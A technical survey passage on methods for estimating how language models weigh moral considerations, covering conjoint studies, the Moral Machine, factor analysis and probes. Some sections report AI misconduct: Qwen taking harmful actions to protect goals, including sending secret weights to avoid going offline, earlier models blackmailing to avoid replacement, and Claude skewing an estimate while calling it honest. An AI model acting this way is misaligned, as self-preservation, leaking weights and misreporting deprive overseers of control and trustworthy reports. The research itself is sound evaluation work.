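If severity and type affect the model's similarity judgments equally, the harms form a square on the map. But badness depends only on severity, so type has a weight of zero. Researchers can estimate such weights by regressing the preference scale on the map, by deliberately varying the items' attributes, or by comparing respondents who disagree.

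### Regressing preferences on the map

Property fitting uses each item's map coordinates to predict its scale value:

*u*ᵢ = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*ᵢ₁ + *b*₂*x*ᵢ₂ + error.

For the four harms, the coefficient is 1 for severity and 0 for type. Together, the coefficients define an arrow on the map that points towards the worst harms.

However, ordinal embedding can produce a map at any angle. If the square is turned by 45 degrees, the same regression gives both axes a weight of 0.71, and a researcher might conclude that two considerations matter. The arrow still points toward the same harms, so the researcher can compare it with a second arrow, fitted by asking the model to rate how severe each harm is and regressing those ratings on the same coordinates. If the two arrows point the same way, the preferences follow severity. The coefficients are easier to interpret directly with SPoSE or VICE, which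 largely fix the axes.

A straight arrow assumes that more of a property is always better or always worse. PREFMAP, a method from J. Douglas Carroll, one of the inventors of INDSCAL, also allows an ideal point, a position that the respondent likes best:

*u*ᵢ = *a* − *w* Σ (*x*ᵢₜ − *y*ₜ)²,

where *y*ₜ is the ideal position on dimension *t*. Suppose four rules for an AI assistant have strictness levels of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a model's ideal is 4. With *w* = 1 and *a* = 0, their utilities are −9, −1, −1 and −9. The best straight line through these is flat, so the vector form gives strictness no weight, although it determines the preferences completely. Adding the square of strictness to the regression recovers the ideal point.

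Every extra term makes overfitting more likely. On average, *p* predictors unrelated to the scale values of *n* items will still account for *p*/(*n* − 1) of the variation. Five unrelated coordinates would account for 17 per cent of the variation among 30 items, and 56 per cent among ten. Researchers should therefore test how well the regression predicts the scale values of items left out of the fit. Leaving out pairs isn't enough, because the same items would appear in other pairs used for the fit.

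The choice of items can also spoil the estimate. The previous section recommended harms of similar seriousness for finding dimensions, but the scale values hardly vary on such a list, so every consideration will seem to have little weight. Estimating weights requires a list with a wide range of seriousness. Correlated attributes are still a problem, because if the physical harms are also harder to undo, an apparent weight on type may really be a weight on permanence.

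### Varying the attributes by design

Conjoint analysis avoids this problem by combining attributes independently. According to *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026), its uses range from estimating what people will pay for a product to finding which features lead them to give AIs moral consideration. The log odds of choosing A over B are

Σ *w*ₖ(*x*ₖᴬ − *x*ₖᴮ),

which is a Bradley-Terry model with each utility replaced by a weighted sum of attributes. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a model of this kind to each country's answers in the Moral Machine, the online experiment about runaway cars. The result is 24 weights per country, which also give predictions for groups of pedestrians that nobody has judged.

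Crossing the attributes can reveal that an irrelevant one affects a model's answers. In one set of sentences, *Value Entanglement* combined three levels of morality with four levels of economic value and asked models to rate the economic value. For Mistral Small 4, the moral level accounted for about two and a half times as much variation in the ratings as the economic level did. For Mistral Medium 3.1, the economic level accounted for about 13 times as much as the moral level. The same design works for comparisons as well as ratings.

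Many studies report an average marginal component effect (AMCE) instead of a weight. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) defines it as the average effect of changing one attribute, given how the other attributes are distributed in the study. The size of an AMCE therefore depends on the items. Suppose a model always calls the more severe harm worse and considers intent only when severity is equal. If severity has two equally common levels, half of all pairs tie on severity, and making a harm deliberate raises its chance of being called worse by 25 percentage points. With ten equally common levels, the same change raises that chance by only 5 points.

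*Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) is a good template for a conjoint study of a language model. It specifies seven attributes and five interactions in advance, corrects for the position of each option, and reports logit coefficients alongside the AMCEs. It calculates trade-offs against price only if higher prices consistently make the model less likely to choose a hotel. Studies that calculate exchange rates between lives would benefit from a similar condition.

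### The Moral Machine with language models

The Moral Machine is the largest conjoint study of moral choices. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports that it collected 39.61 million choices from 2.3 million people. The global AMCE for age was 0.49, meaning people were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the young than the old. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023) applied the method to chatbots, and bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) extended it to 52 models in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*.

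GPT-4's AMCEs for sparing humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones were above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. This needn't mean that GPT-4 gave these attributes more weight, because an AMCE reflects both the strength of a preference and how consistently respondents express it. If 80 per cent of people would spare the larger group, their AMCE is 0.6, while a model that always sides with the majority has an AMCE of 1.

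Some effects also changed abruptly between versions. Early releases of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians (−0.7), and a later one favoured pedestrians just as strongly (0.7). This reversal could be a change in how the model answers rather than in what it values. The models had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2", and Oh and Demberg found that replacing these labels changed models' answers.

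Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 configurations with up to a trillion parameters. Most judged 10,000 dilemmas, while those that reasoned first judged 5,000. He calculated nine AMCEs for each configuration and measured the straight-line distance *D* between these and the human AMCEs. Larger models were closer to people, with

*D* ∝ (number of parameters)^(−0.10).

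A model ten times larger was therefore about 21 per cent closer, and size accounted for half of the variation in log distance. Reasoning also reduced the distance, by an estimated 30 per cent at a billion parameters and 9 per cent at 100 billion, based on Takemoto's coefficients. He used outside estimates for the size of closed models, so their place on the curve is uncertain.

Random answers alone don't explain why small models did worse. A model that answered at random would have nine AMCEs of zero, a distance of about 1.1 from the human values. On Takemoto's fitted line, a model with a billion parameters is further away, at about 1.4, so such models must have effects that people lack. For example, bin Ahmad and Takemoto found that several small Llama models preferred to spare men.

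The nine separate AMCEs are more useful than the distance for estimating weights, because two models can be equally far from people for different reasons. Interpreting the distance also requires deciding what counts as close. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested 19 models in over 100 languages and concluded that most did not align strongly with human preferences. Chawla and colleagues found several orderings in many models' Moral Machine answers, so an AMCE near zero could be the average of two strong, opposing preferences.

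### Weighing goals against harms

The Moral Machine studies give each attribute only two levels. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) instead measured two scales separately in Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model, and tested whether they predict what the model does when the two conflict. Earlier safety tests had found models blackmailing an executive to avoid replacement, and Jaipersaud and Creager treat such cases as a choice between losing a goal and doing harm.

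They wrote 14 goals. Twelve concerned the model's own continuity, an institution's objectives, one person's welfare or many people's welfare, with three levels of importance for each. These ranged from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing 100 deaths. The other two, preserving the model's harmlessness and serving American interests, came from existing safety tests. They also wrote 18 harms, with three levels of severity in each of six categories, including deception and coercion. Pairing every goal with every harm gave 252 conflicts.

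The method had three steps:

1. Qwen compared all 91 pairs of goals (which loss would be worse?) and all 231 pairs of harms, including four extra outcomes for reference. Each pair appeared in five wordings and both orders.
2. The researchers read the answer probabilities and fitted a Bradley-Terry scale to the goals and another to the harms. The scales agreed with the direction of 99 per cent of the goal comparisons and 98 per cent of the harm comparisons.
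3. Qwen then chose, for each conflict, between doing the harm and losing the goal. The margin is the logit of the harmful answer minus the logit of refusing.

They predicted the margin with

α + β_G × (importance of the goal) − β_H × (severity of the harm).

*R*² is the share of variation in the margins that a regression predicts, here for conflicts left out of the fit:

| Predictors | Held-out *R*² |
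|---|---|
| Importance of the goal | .234 |
| Severity of the harm | .302 |
| Both scales | .558 |
| Both scales, with an adjustment for each category of harm | .590 |
| Both scales, with an interaction | .592 |
| A separate effect for every goal and every harm | .810 |
| The same, with a simple interaction | .888 |

The scales were built from comparisons that never paired a goal with a harm, yet together they predicted more than half of the variation in Qwen's choices. They did almost as well when the goal (.544) or the harm (.557) had been left out of the regression. Both scales clearly have weight in Qwen's choices, but their relative weights depend on the list of goals and harms. A narrower range of goals would have made importance look less influential.

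The separate effects raise *R*² from .558 to .810, even though they are still additive, so a goal shifts the margin by the same amount whatever the harm. About a quarter of the variation therefore depends on the particular goal or harm beyond what its place on the scale captures. Qwen might rank one harm below another when comparing them directly, but be less likely to accept it in exchange for a goal.

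Some of this gap probably comes from considerations that the scales don't measure. Safety training might have made Qwen especially reluctant to do certain things, but adjusting for the category of harm added only .032. The regressions did not adjust for families of goals, so one of the missing considerations could be whether a loss falls on Qwen or on other people.

The gap could also come from distortion in the scales. The regression assumes that each unit on a scale has the same effect, but the Bradley-Terry model estimates distances poorly when answers are nearly unanimous. Separate effects would correct any such distortion. Replacing each straight line with a curve that always rises, and checking how much of the gap remains, would help to distinguish the explanations.

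### From a letter to an action

Jaipersaud and Creager next tested whether Qwen acts on its choice. After the one-letter answer, they sent a new message asking Qwen to make a tool call, a structured command to a piece of software. One available action did the harm and the other declined to do it. In some runs the researchers inserted the answer themselves, so they could see what Qwen did even after an answer it would rarely give.

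Qwen did the harm about 98.1 per cent of the time after a harmful answer and 3.4 per cent after a refusal. If *w* is the probability of the harmful answer, the probability of the harmful action is therefore about

0.034 + 0.947*w*.

Letting these rates vary with the conflict hardly improved the predictions. But the test made consistency easy. The prompt described a fictional sandbox, offered only two actions and left the earlier answer in view, so Qwen may have been matching the letter it had given earlier.

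The agreement weakened when the researchers wrote 94 of the conflicts as short scenarios. The margins in the scenarios followed

−7.53 + 1.10 × (original margin).

The slope is close to 1, so the scenarios mostly lowered every margin by a similar amount, as they would if the weights were stable and the framing added a constant. The constant is large enough to turn an even choice into odds of about 1,900 to 1 against harm. The order of the conflicts changed somewhat, though, with a rank correlation of .69.

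The probability of harm also depended on the form of the answer. It averaged 37.5 per cent when Qwen answered with a letter, 47.8 per cent when it described its next step in words, and 73.8 per cent when it made a tool call. In one conflict, Qwen could avoid ten minutes offline by sending secret model weights to an outsider. Qwen gave the harmful answer a probability of 84 per cent in the original question. When it answered with a letter in the scenario, the probability fell below 0.1 per cent, yet it sent the weights in all ten written answers and all ten tool calls. A forced choice can therefore mispredict behaviour even in the same scenario.

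Finally, Qwen used several tools to work through a simulated mailbox. In one version, it saw all the messages and was told that the harmful action was the only way to save the goal. In another, it saw the messages but wasn't told this, and in a third, it had to find and open the messages itself.

| Setting | Did the harm | Neither did the harm nor refused | Harmful share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
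| Scenario, written answer | 47.8% | 8% | 52% |
| Scenario, tool call | 73.8% | 13% | 85% |
| Mailbox, harmful action named | 45.3% | 23% | 59% |
| Mailbox, messages shown | 25.4% | 42% | 43% |
| Mailbox, messages unopened | 2.8% | 84% | 18% |

In most runs Qwen never reached the decision about whether to do harm, so an estimate of harm's weight based only on the 2.8 per cent in the last row would be much too high. The falling share in the last column is some evidence of reluctance to do harm, but that reluctance may not extend to other goals and harms. A language model classified the runs, and one of the researchers agreed with it on 25 of 30.

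### Using differences between respondents

If several models have utilities for the same outcomes, factor analysis looks for a few dimensions that reproduce them all:

*u*ₘᵢ ≈ Σ *w*ₘₜ *f*ₜᵢ,

where *f*ₜᵢ is outcome *i*'s position on dimension *t*, and *w*ₘₜ is model *m*'s weight on it. The earlier principal component analysis of policy utilities, which found a left–right axis, is a close relative. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) applied the idea to models' scores on named values and kept five factors.

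Unfolding, which Clyde Coombs introduced, places respondents and items in the same space and assumes that each respondent prefers nearby items. Suppose policies A, B, C and D lie at 1, 4, 6 and 10 on a line. A respondent at 3 ranks them B, A, C, D, and one at 7.5 ranks them C, D, B, A. Four items have 24 possible rankings, but a line allows at most seven of them, so the other rankings are evidence against a single dimension. Unfolding suits policies better than harms. If every model prefers less harm to more, they all give the same ranking, and we can't infer distances from it.

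*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) fits a vector version of this idea to language models' judgments of one another. Two models reply to the same prompt, and a third decides which reply better fits a written set of principles, such as "universal kindness", without knowing which model wrote which. Each judge *i* has a "lens" vector *u*ᵢ, and each author *j* has a "disposition" vector *v*ⱼ. The paper uses Davidson's statistical model, which allows ties, and author *j*'s log strength according to judge *i* is the dot product *u*ᵢ·*v*ⱼ.

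In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku played 20 historical figures. With two dimensions, the personas' lenses ranged from those of secular figures such as Richard Feynman to those of religious ones such as Pope Francis, which suggests that the personas understood kindness differently. But the coordinates aren't weights with a fixed meaning, because stretching an axis for the lenses and shrinking it to match for the dispositions leaves every prediction the same. When 37 models judged one another, predictions kept improving up to about 30 dimensions, so two dimensions would leave out a lot.

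Chang and colleagues also gave five models the same five personas. The persona accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in kindness scores and the underlying model for 21 per cent. The persona's share includes effects specific to particular combinations of model and persona, so 79 per cent is an upper limit. The scores measure how other models judge the replies. A model's lens describes how it judges kindness, which may differ from how much weight it gives kindness in its own choices.

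### Sorting 140 statements

Q methodology is another way to use disagreement. Each respondent sorts the same statements into columns from most to least important, with a fixed number of places in each column. The researcher then correlates respondents instead of statements to find groups with similar sorts. Each group's typical sort represents a viewpoint.

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, gave 140 moral statements to 35 people and 12 language models. The people sorted the statements into nine columns, with eight in each extreme column and 28 in the middle. The researchers found three viewpoints, which they called Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability. These viewpoints barely changed when any one person was left out.

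Each language model ranked all 140 statements ten times at each of two temperatures, and a program put the rankings into the same columns. The models matched the human structure poorly. The best score was 0.37, for GPT-5.1, where 1 is a perfect match. But the human structure comes from differences between people, while each model's structure comes from differences between its own repeated answers. As with Rozen and colleagues' value maps, a model with perfectly stable priorities would therefore have no differences to analyze. Two Qwen 3 models gave identical sorts every time, so their scores were undefined.

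Comparing a model's average sort with each human viewpoint is easier to interpret. The best correlation was 0.33, and the median model's closest match was 0.14. The task's difficulty may explain some of the mismatch. For GPT-5.1, repeated sorts correlated at about 0.48, and rewording the prompt reduced the rank correlation between average sorts to 0.10 at a temperature of zero and 0.30 at 0.7. Getting the same order of 140 statements on repeated runs at a temperature of 0.7 is also suspicious, since a model could produce it by copying the list's order. Shuffling the statements for each run would test this.

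To find viewpoints among models, it would be better to analyse many models' average sorts together, so that the differences are between models rather than between repeats.

### Dimensions between models and within them

Like the earlier analysis of policy utilities, factor analysis of differences misses any weight that all the models share. Subtract the average model's utilities, and what remains for model *m* is

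Σ (*w*ₘₜ − average *w*ₜ) *f*ₜᵢ.

If three models all weight severity at 5 but weight intent at 1, 2 and 3, severity disappears from this expression. The analysis then finds only intent, although severity matters more to every model. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a similar pattern on two dimensions that explain much of the variation in human values worldwide. People in five countries differed widely on them, but all 21 language models leaned the same way. An analysis of those models alone could easily miss both dimensions.

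The opposite error is also possible. If three models give harm and fairness weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 2, and 3 and 3, the analysis finds one dimension that combines them, although each model weighs the two separately. A dimension may also not concern values at all. If models rank options in the same order but some answer more decisively, their utilities differ in spread, and decisiveness will appear as a factor. Model size could have a similar effect. In *CogBattery* (2026), the main component of 54 models' scores on cognitive tasks correlated at about 0.80 with the logarithm of their size.

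Researchers can check whether a factor depends on one company's models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) repeated a five-factor analysis 17 times, leaving out a different developer each time. Researchers can also hold the base model constant. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) used prompts and further training to make 73 to 89 variants of each of three base models. It found the same three behavioural factors in all three, with a similarity of at least 0.92, compared with 0.58 for the top 5 per cent of random data. Model size can't explain these factors, because variants of the same base model are the same size. But the factors describe which behaviours change together when someone alters a model, and they needn't be considerations that affect the unaltered model's choices.

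### Choosing a method

| Method | Main assumption | Data needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on a map | The map includes every consideration that matters | Similarity and preference judgments on the same items, ideally 100 or more | Giving weight to a dimension that only accompanies the real cause |
| Attributes varied by design | The researcher has thought of the right attributes | Items that combine the attributes independently | Missing an attribute, or making the model attend to one by spelling it out |
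| Differences between respondents | Respondents share dimensions but weigh them differently | Many models or people who judge the same items | Missing weights that everyone shares, or mistaking size or decisiveness for a value |

Designed attributes give the strongest evidence about a single model's weights, because the researcher controls what changes. Regression on a map is more useful beforehand, for finding attributes that nobody had thought to vary. Differences between respondents are best for explaining why models disagree.

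Suppose a map suggests five attributes. Giving each attribute two levels produces 32 harms, which form 496 pairs. Presenting each pair in both orders and with both assignments of labels takes 1,984 calls if the model's probabilities are available, or 9,920 if the researcher samples each version five times instead. The researcher can then fit the choices once with five weights and once with a separate utility for every harm, and compare how well the two fits predict held-out pairs. If the separate utilities do much better, the five weights leave something out, which could be an interaction between attributes or a consideration that nobody varied. The researcher can look for it in the harms that the weights predict worst.

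## Checking the result against behaviour and internal representations

A weight that predicts a language model's choices between harms may predict nothing else the model does. Suppose a study finds that a model gives great weight to intent. Researchers can test that finding at five levels, from easiest to hardest:

| Level | What the researcher changes | What a pass makes less likely |
|---|---|---|
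| New pairs | Same harms, in pairs the fit didn't use | The weight fits noise in particular answers |
| New items | Harms written after the fit | The weight depends on quirks of the original list |
| New wording | Phrasing, labels and frame | The weight belongs to one version of the question |
| Open-ended answers | No options to choose from | The forced choice created the preference |
| Actions with consequences | The model does something that affects an outcome | The weight affects only answers about values |

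Most published scales pass at the first level, often with accuracy above 90 per cent. Results at the last two levels are rarer and more mixed. The largest models in "Utility Engineering" usually named the painting with the highest fitted utility when given no list of options. However, Qwen 2.5 32B made a harmful tool call that its one-letter answers had suggested was very unlikely.

### Predicting other behaviour from a ranking of values

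Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, tried to use a model's values as an early warning of risky behaviour. They took 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care, from the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to expand 1,040 short questions about AI risk into more than 10,000 dilemmas, then randomly selected 3,000 to form a dataset called AIRiskDilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but exposing the manipulation would halt trials that are helping terminal patients.

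Claude also labelled each action with the values that support it. When a model picks an action, this counts as a win for that action's values over the other action's values. The researchers rank the values by calculating Elo ratings from these wins. Elo ratings are used in chess and are related to the Bradley-Terry scale. The researchers call this procedure LitmusValues.

Every flagship model ranked privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning came near the bottom. Creativity's low rank may be weak evidence of how much the models value it, because choices labelled with creativity were 2.89 times as likely as other choices to involve power seeking. A model that was only trying to avoid power seeking would therefore rank creativity low.

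Chiu and colleagues read such ratios as evidence that values predict risky behaviour. But Claude labelled the same actions with both values and risks. If certain value and risk labels tend to occur together in the dataset, a model that chose at random would show similar ratios. Comparing each ratio with the one for random choices would show how much of it is due to the model's own choices.

The HarmBench test is more independent. HarmBench uses automated attacks to test whether a model will help with misuse such as cybercrime, which AIRiskDilemmas doesn't cover. Across 28 models, those with higher ratings for privacy (a rank correlation of 0.51), truthfulness (0.43) and respect (0.40) tended to score as safer, while those with higher ratings for sustainability (−0.55), learning (−0.49) and care (−0.48) tended to score as less safe.

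These are the only six significant results among the 16 values tested. After a standard correction for multiple tests, only sustainability would remain significant, and it is hard to see why valuing sustainability would make a model help with cybercrime. The correlations are also between models, and a developer that trains hard for safety may produce both a high rating for privacy and a good HarmBench score. The ranking could therefore be a useful warning sign without explaining the behaviour.

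*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, a research note by an author who signs as Tim, uses chat requests instead of dilemmas. The requests come from *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), for which Jifan Zhang and colleagues generated 43,960 requests that each bring two of 3,302 values into conflict. An automatic grader scored how strongly each reply expressed the two values. Tim counted the value with the higher score as the winner and fitted a Bradley-Terry scale for each model.

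He then fitted the scale to 90 per cent of the questions, predicted the answers to the rest, and repeated this 50 times. Accuracy was 88.1 per cent for Grok-4 and 85.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 62.4 per cent for o4-mini. Guessing would score 50 per cent. This test is harder than most because the questions cover under 1 per cent of the possible pairs of values, and each held-out question is a new request.

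The grading adds further uncertainty. In one request, a user who claimed to be helping the police asked how to recover deleted files from a suspect's hard drive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined, and the grader gave its refusal 2 out of 6 for "legal justice" and 0 for "experience sharing". The refusal therefore counts as a win for legal justice, although caution about an unverified user would explain the refusal just as well.

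Tim ran an open-ended test with Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which an AI agent holds a long conversation with the model under study. He tested four of the more predictable models on 20 pairs of values, with four conversations per pair. The rankings predicted better than chance which value a model would express more strongly, though less well for GPT-4.1 mini, whose values lie closer together. On its scale, "dramatic craft" is 1.73 above "narrative restraint", which implies an 85 per cent win rate, whereas Grok-4's gap of 7.10 implies 99.9 per cent. The pairs had large predicted differences, so the test shows that large gaps carry over to conversation but does not cover small ones.

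Tim also rewrote borderline requests to appeal to values each model ranked highly. Grok-4 ranks "academic excellence" highly, so he added a boast about a calculus exam to an insulting request about women drivers. Overall, the rewriting didn't reduce refusals. Safety training may override other values here, as Tim suggests, but the test is weak. Mentioning an exam doesn't make insulting women promote academic excellence, so a model that cared deeply about academic excellence would still have no reason to comply.

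Asking for open-ended answers can also change the ranking. Andy Liu and colleagues built ConflictScope to generate scenarios that set two values against each other (*Generative value conflicts reveal LLM priorities*, 2025). *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models moved from "protective" values, such as harmlessness, towards "personal" ones, such as the user's autonomy, once they no longer had to pick one of two options. A forced-choice ranking could therefore overstate how protective a model will be in conversation.

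### What neutral answers do to the comparison

Chiu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet directly which of two named values was more important. Researchers call these answers stated preferences, and call choices in dilemmas revealed preferences. Both models ranked privacy 14th of 16 values when asked and first in the dilemmas. The rank correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With 16 values, the standard error is about 0.26, so the rankings look unrelated rather than opposed.

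Mahajan and colleagues repeated the comparison with 24 models and showed that the result depends heavily on the answers allowed. In some conditions, they also let a model reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends", and they left these neutral replies out of the rankings.

| Questions about named values | Dilemmas | Agreement between the two rankings | Correlation of agreement with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
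| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

The last column covers 16 models, and only the 0.58 is statistically significant.

The improvement in the second row makes sense if forced choice turns weak leanings into wins and losses. Noise of this kind lowers a correlation even when the underlying priorities agree:

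observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of list 1 × reliability of list 2).

If both lists had a reliability of 0.5 (an invented figure), identical priorities would produce a correlation of only 0.5 between them. Dropping the weak comparisons makes the list of stated values more reliable.

In the third row, removing the neutral replies often leaves too few choices to rank the values. Some Mistral models gave neutral replies to nearly all the dilemmas. The removal also changes the mix of dilemmas, since a model will presumably still choose when one side is clearly stronger. A low correlation in this row is therefore poor evidence that a model acts against its stated values. The neutral replies also suggest that many models have no complete ordering of the 16 values.

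Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking of priorities into its system prompt before the dilemmas. Agreement between the ranking and the model's choices rose for a few models and fell for many, including all the Claude models. The researchers report that a similar intervention in ConflictScope improved alignment by about 23 per cent with three values but only about 4 per cent with six, so long lists of priorities may be hard to apply.

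A mismatch can also come from beliefs instead of values. A model that values privacy may still disclose a secret if it expects the disclosure to prevent a disaster. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate the two in medical diagnosis by asking for the model's probabilities as well as its decision. In the simplest case, where *p* is the probability of disease, it pays to treat when

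*p* × (cost of a missed case) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of needless treatment).

A model that treats patients once the probability of disease reaches 10 per cent behaves as if a missed case were nine times as bad as a needless treatment. Yamin and colleagues fitted such weights for several models and found that many made fairly consistent decisions but described their own objectives poorly. Dilemma studies could use the same method by asking the model how likely each consequence is.

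### Advice, effort and chosen tasks

Preferences are most likely to affect behaviour that closely resembles the question used to measure them. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had five unnamed frontier models compare 72 entities that a person might give money to. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The rankings from the two tasks correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. When the researchers removed the instructions that discouraged refusals, all five models also refused more often for entities they ranked lower.

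The donation test mostly rewords the original comparison, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I support?" are nearly the same question. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the model to give its own opinion. The result still matters because the model's advice can influence a real user.

The effect mostly disappeared when the preference was irrelevant to the task. The models answered reading questions for a user who would donate any winnings to a named entity. Two were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no clear relationship. On longer tasks that required tools, none of the five showed an effect.

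Zhou and Ackerman ran the most direct test of whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. After fitting utilities for lives saved and for US policies, they had the same seven models write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won a competition. In each pair of entries, one outcome came from the top third of that model's utility scale and the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the entries in both orders without seeing the outcomes.

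The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt, to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice:

| Difference between the two prompts | Win rate of the first | Clear effects, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Appeal for maximum effort, against no appeal | 76.8% | 25 |
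| "You are a world-class" writer, against "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% | – |

The 95 per cent interval for the first row runs from 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, so any average effect of preferred outcomes is small. A wider gap in utility didn't increase the effect, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays. The appeal for effort easily beat the plain prompt, which shows that the models weren't already doing their best, but preferred outcomes didn't beat it.

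In a similar competition, the models wrote worse entries when the outcomes were harmful, so they did respond to what was at stake. This suggests they believed in the sponsor, but they may not have, because safety training could produce the same response whether or not a model believes the story.

Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful outcomes separately and didn't put them on the utility scales. If the models would rank these outcomes far below everything else, very low utilities may affect effort after all. Adding them to the comparison lists would test this.

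Quality of work may also be a poor test of a model's values, because developers train models to help every user well. Similarly, a doctor can strongly prefer one patient's company and still treat all patients with equal care. Values may instead affect behaviour where a model has to use its judgment and nobody can easily check the answer.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports several effects of this kind. In one task, a user asks for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and adds that a good cause will receive money if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold. Most models' estimates shifted in the direction that helped the good cause. In one run, the good cause would receive money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6's estimate fell from 54 million to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million, while its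 summarised reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

In another task, a user asked for a random choice between two leisure activities. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked activities that they had said they preferred in a separate conversation. An exploratory experiment also found that a model put more effort into a money transfer when it favoured the recipient. So Zhou and Ackerman's result holds for written work in a competition, but it doesn't show that preferences have no influence on behaviour. Their suggestion that seemingly misaligned preferences aren't necessarily a safety concern should also be limited to that kind of work.

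### When a choice has consequences

Many studies use the term "revealed preference" for the choices a model makes in hypothetical scenarios. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models whether sacrificing one life to save five was acceptable, then had them decide whether a car should swerve. They found that small changes to a prompt often reversed a choice. However, some of their comparisons don't test consistency. In one, they asked whether *people* care more about looks than money when choosing a partner, then asked the model to choose a partner for itself. A model can answer these two questions differently without contradicting itself.

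In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that nothing in such stories actually happens. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the chosen one. The models tended to prefer explaining concepts to making ethical judgments, and technical work to real estate work. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would probably dislike. When the two tasks were of the same kind but different lengths, the models chose the shorter one more often for tedious work, such as sorting words, than for creative work.

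This design is closer to real use, but the model still states its choice in the first line of its reply, much as it would when answering a hypothetical question. We can't tell whether having to do the task changed any choices, because Wang and colleagues had no version in which the model chose without doing it, though one would be easy to add.

Their data also show that position bias can affect a behavioural test. Preference cycles on the questions became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. On the occupational tasks, the correlation was only −0.25, and not significant, after the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias. They prefer the unfiltered results because they consider cycles incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable for predicting choices but not for measuring values.

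### What a probe can confirm

Researchers can also look for a dimension inside the network. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* did this in 14 models for the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find a direction for care, the researchers took the average internal activity for scenarios about care and subtracted the average for comparison scenarios:

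*v* = mean activity (care) − mean activity (comparison).

Reddit posts' positions along each direction matched the labels people had given the posts. Adding a multiple of *v* to a model's internal activity while it was answering shifted its moral judgments predictably. The directions were already present in base models.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how separate such directions are by training probes for six foundations (the five above plus liberty) on small base models. On average, two directions were about 75 degrees apart, where 90 would mean unrelated. Directions for comparable non-moral topics were almost exactly 90 degrees apart, so the moral directions seem to share something.

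The theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one group and the other three foundations form a second. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence of this, but six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so his test could not have produced a *p*-value below 0.10. Each of his probes also had 2,049 parameters but was trained on only 64 texts. Many directions can separate so few texts perfectly, so high accuracy is weak evidence that a probe has found the right one.

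Both studies began with a list of foundations from psychology. A probe is trained to find whatever its labels describe, so finding a direction for loyalty doesn't show that loyalty affects the model's choices, or that the model would group harms by loyalty without those labels. The labels can also fail to isolate the attribute. *Value Entanglement*, cited earlier for confusion between moral and economic value, found that some models also confuse moral value with grammaticality. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen 2.5 7B rated the grammar of a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77, and that of one about funding clean water at 9.29. Its moral and grammar ratings correlated at 0.46, compared with 0.05 for people's. The closed models tested didn't show this effect for grammar.

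The link between morality and grammar remained (at 0.40) among sentences that were equally predictable to the model at every level of grammar, so the fact that immoral and ungrammatical sentences are both unusual doesn't fully explain it. The researchers also built a grammar direction from the model's internal representations of correct and incorrect sentences. It separated new pairs of that kind well, but when sentences also varied in morality, it responded to both. A probe for "intent" could likewise respond to severity, and a test set in which severity never changes wouldn't reveal this.

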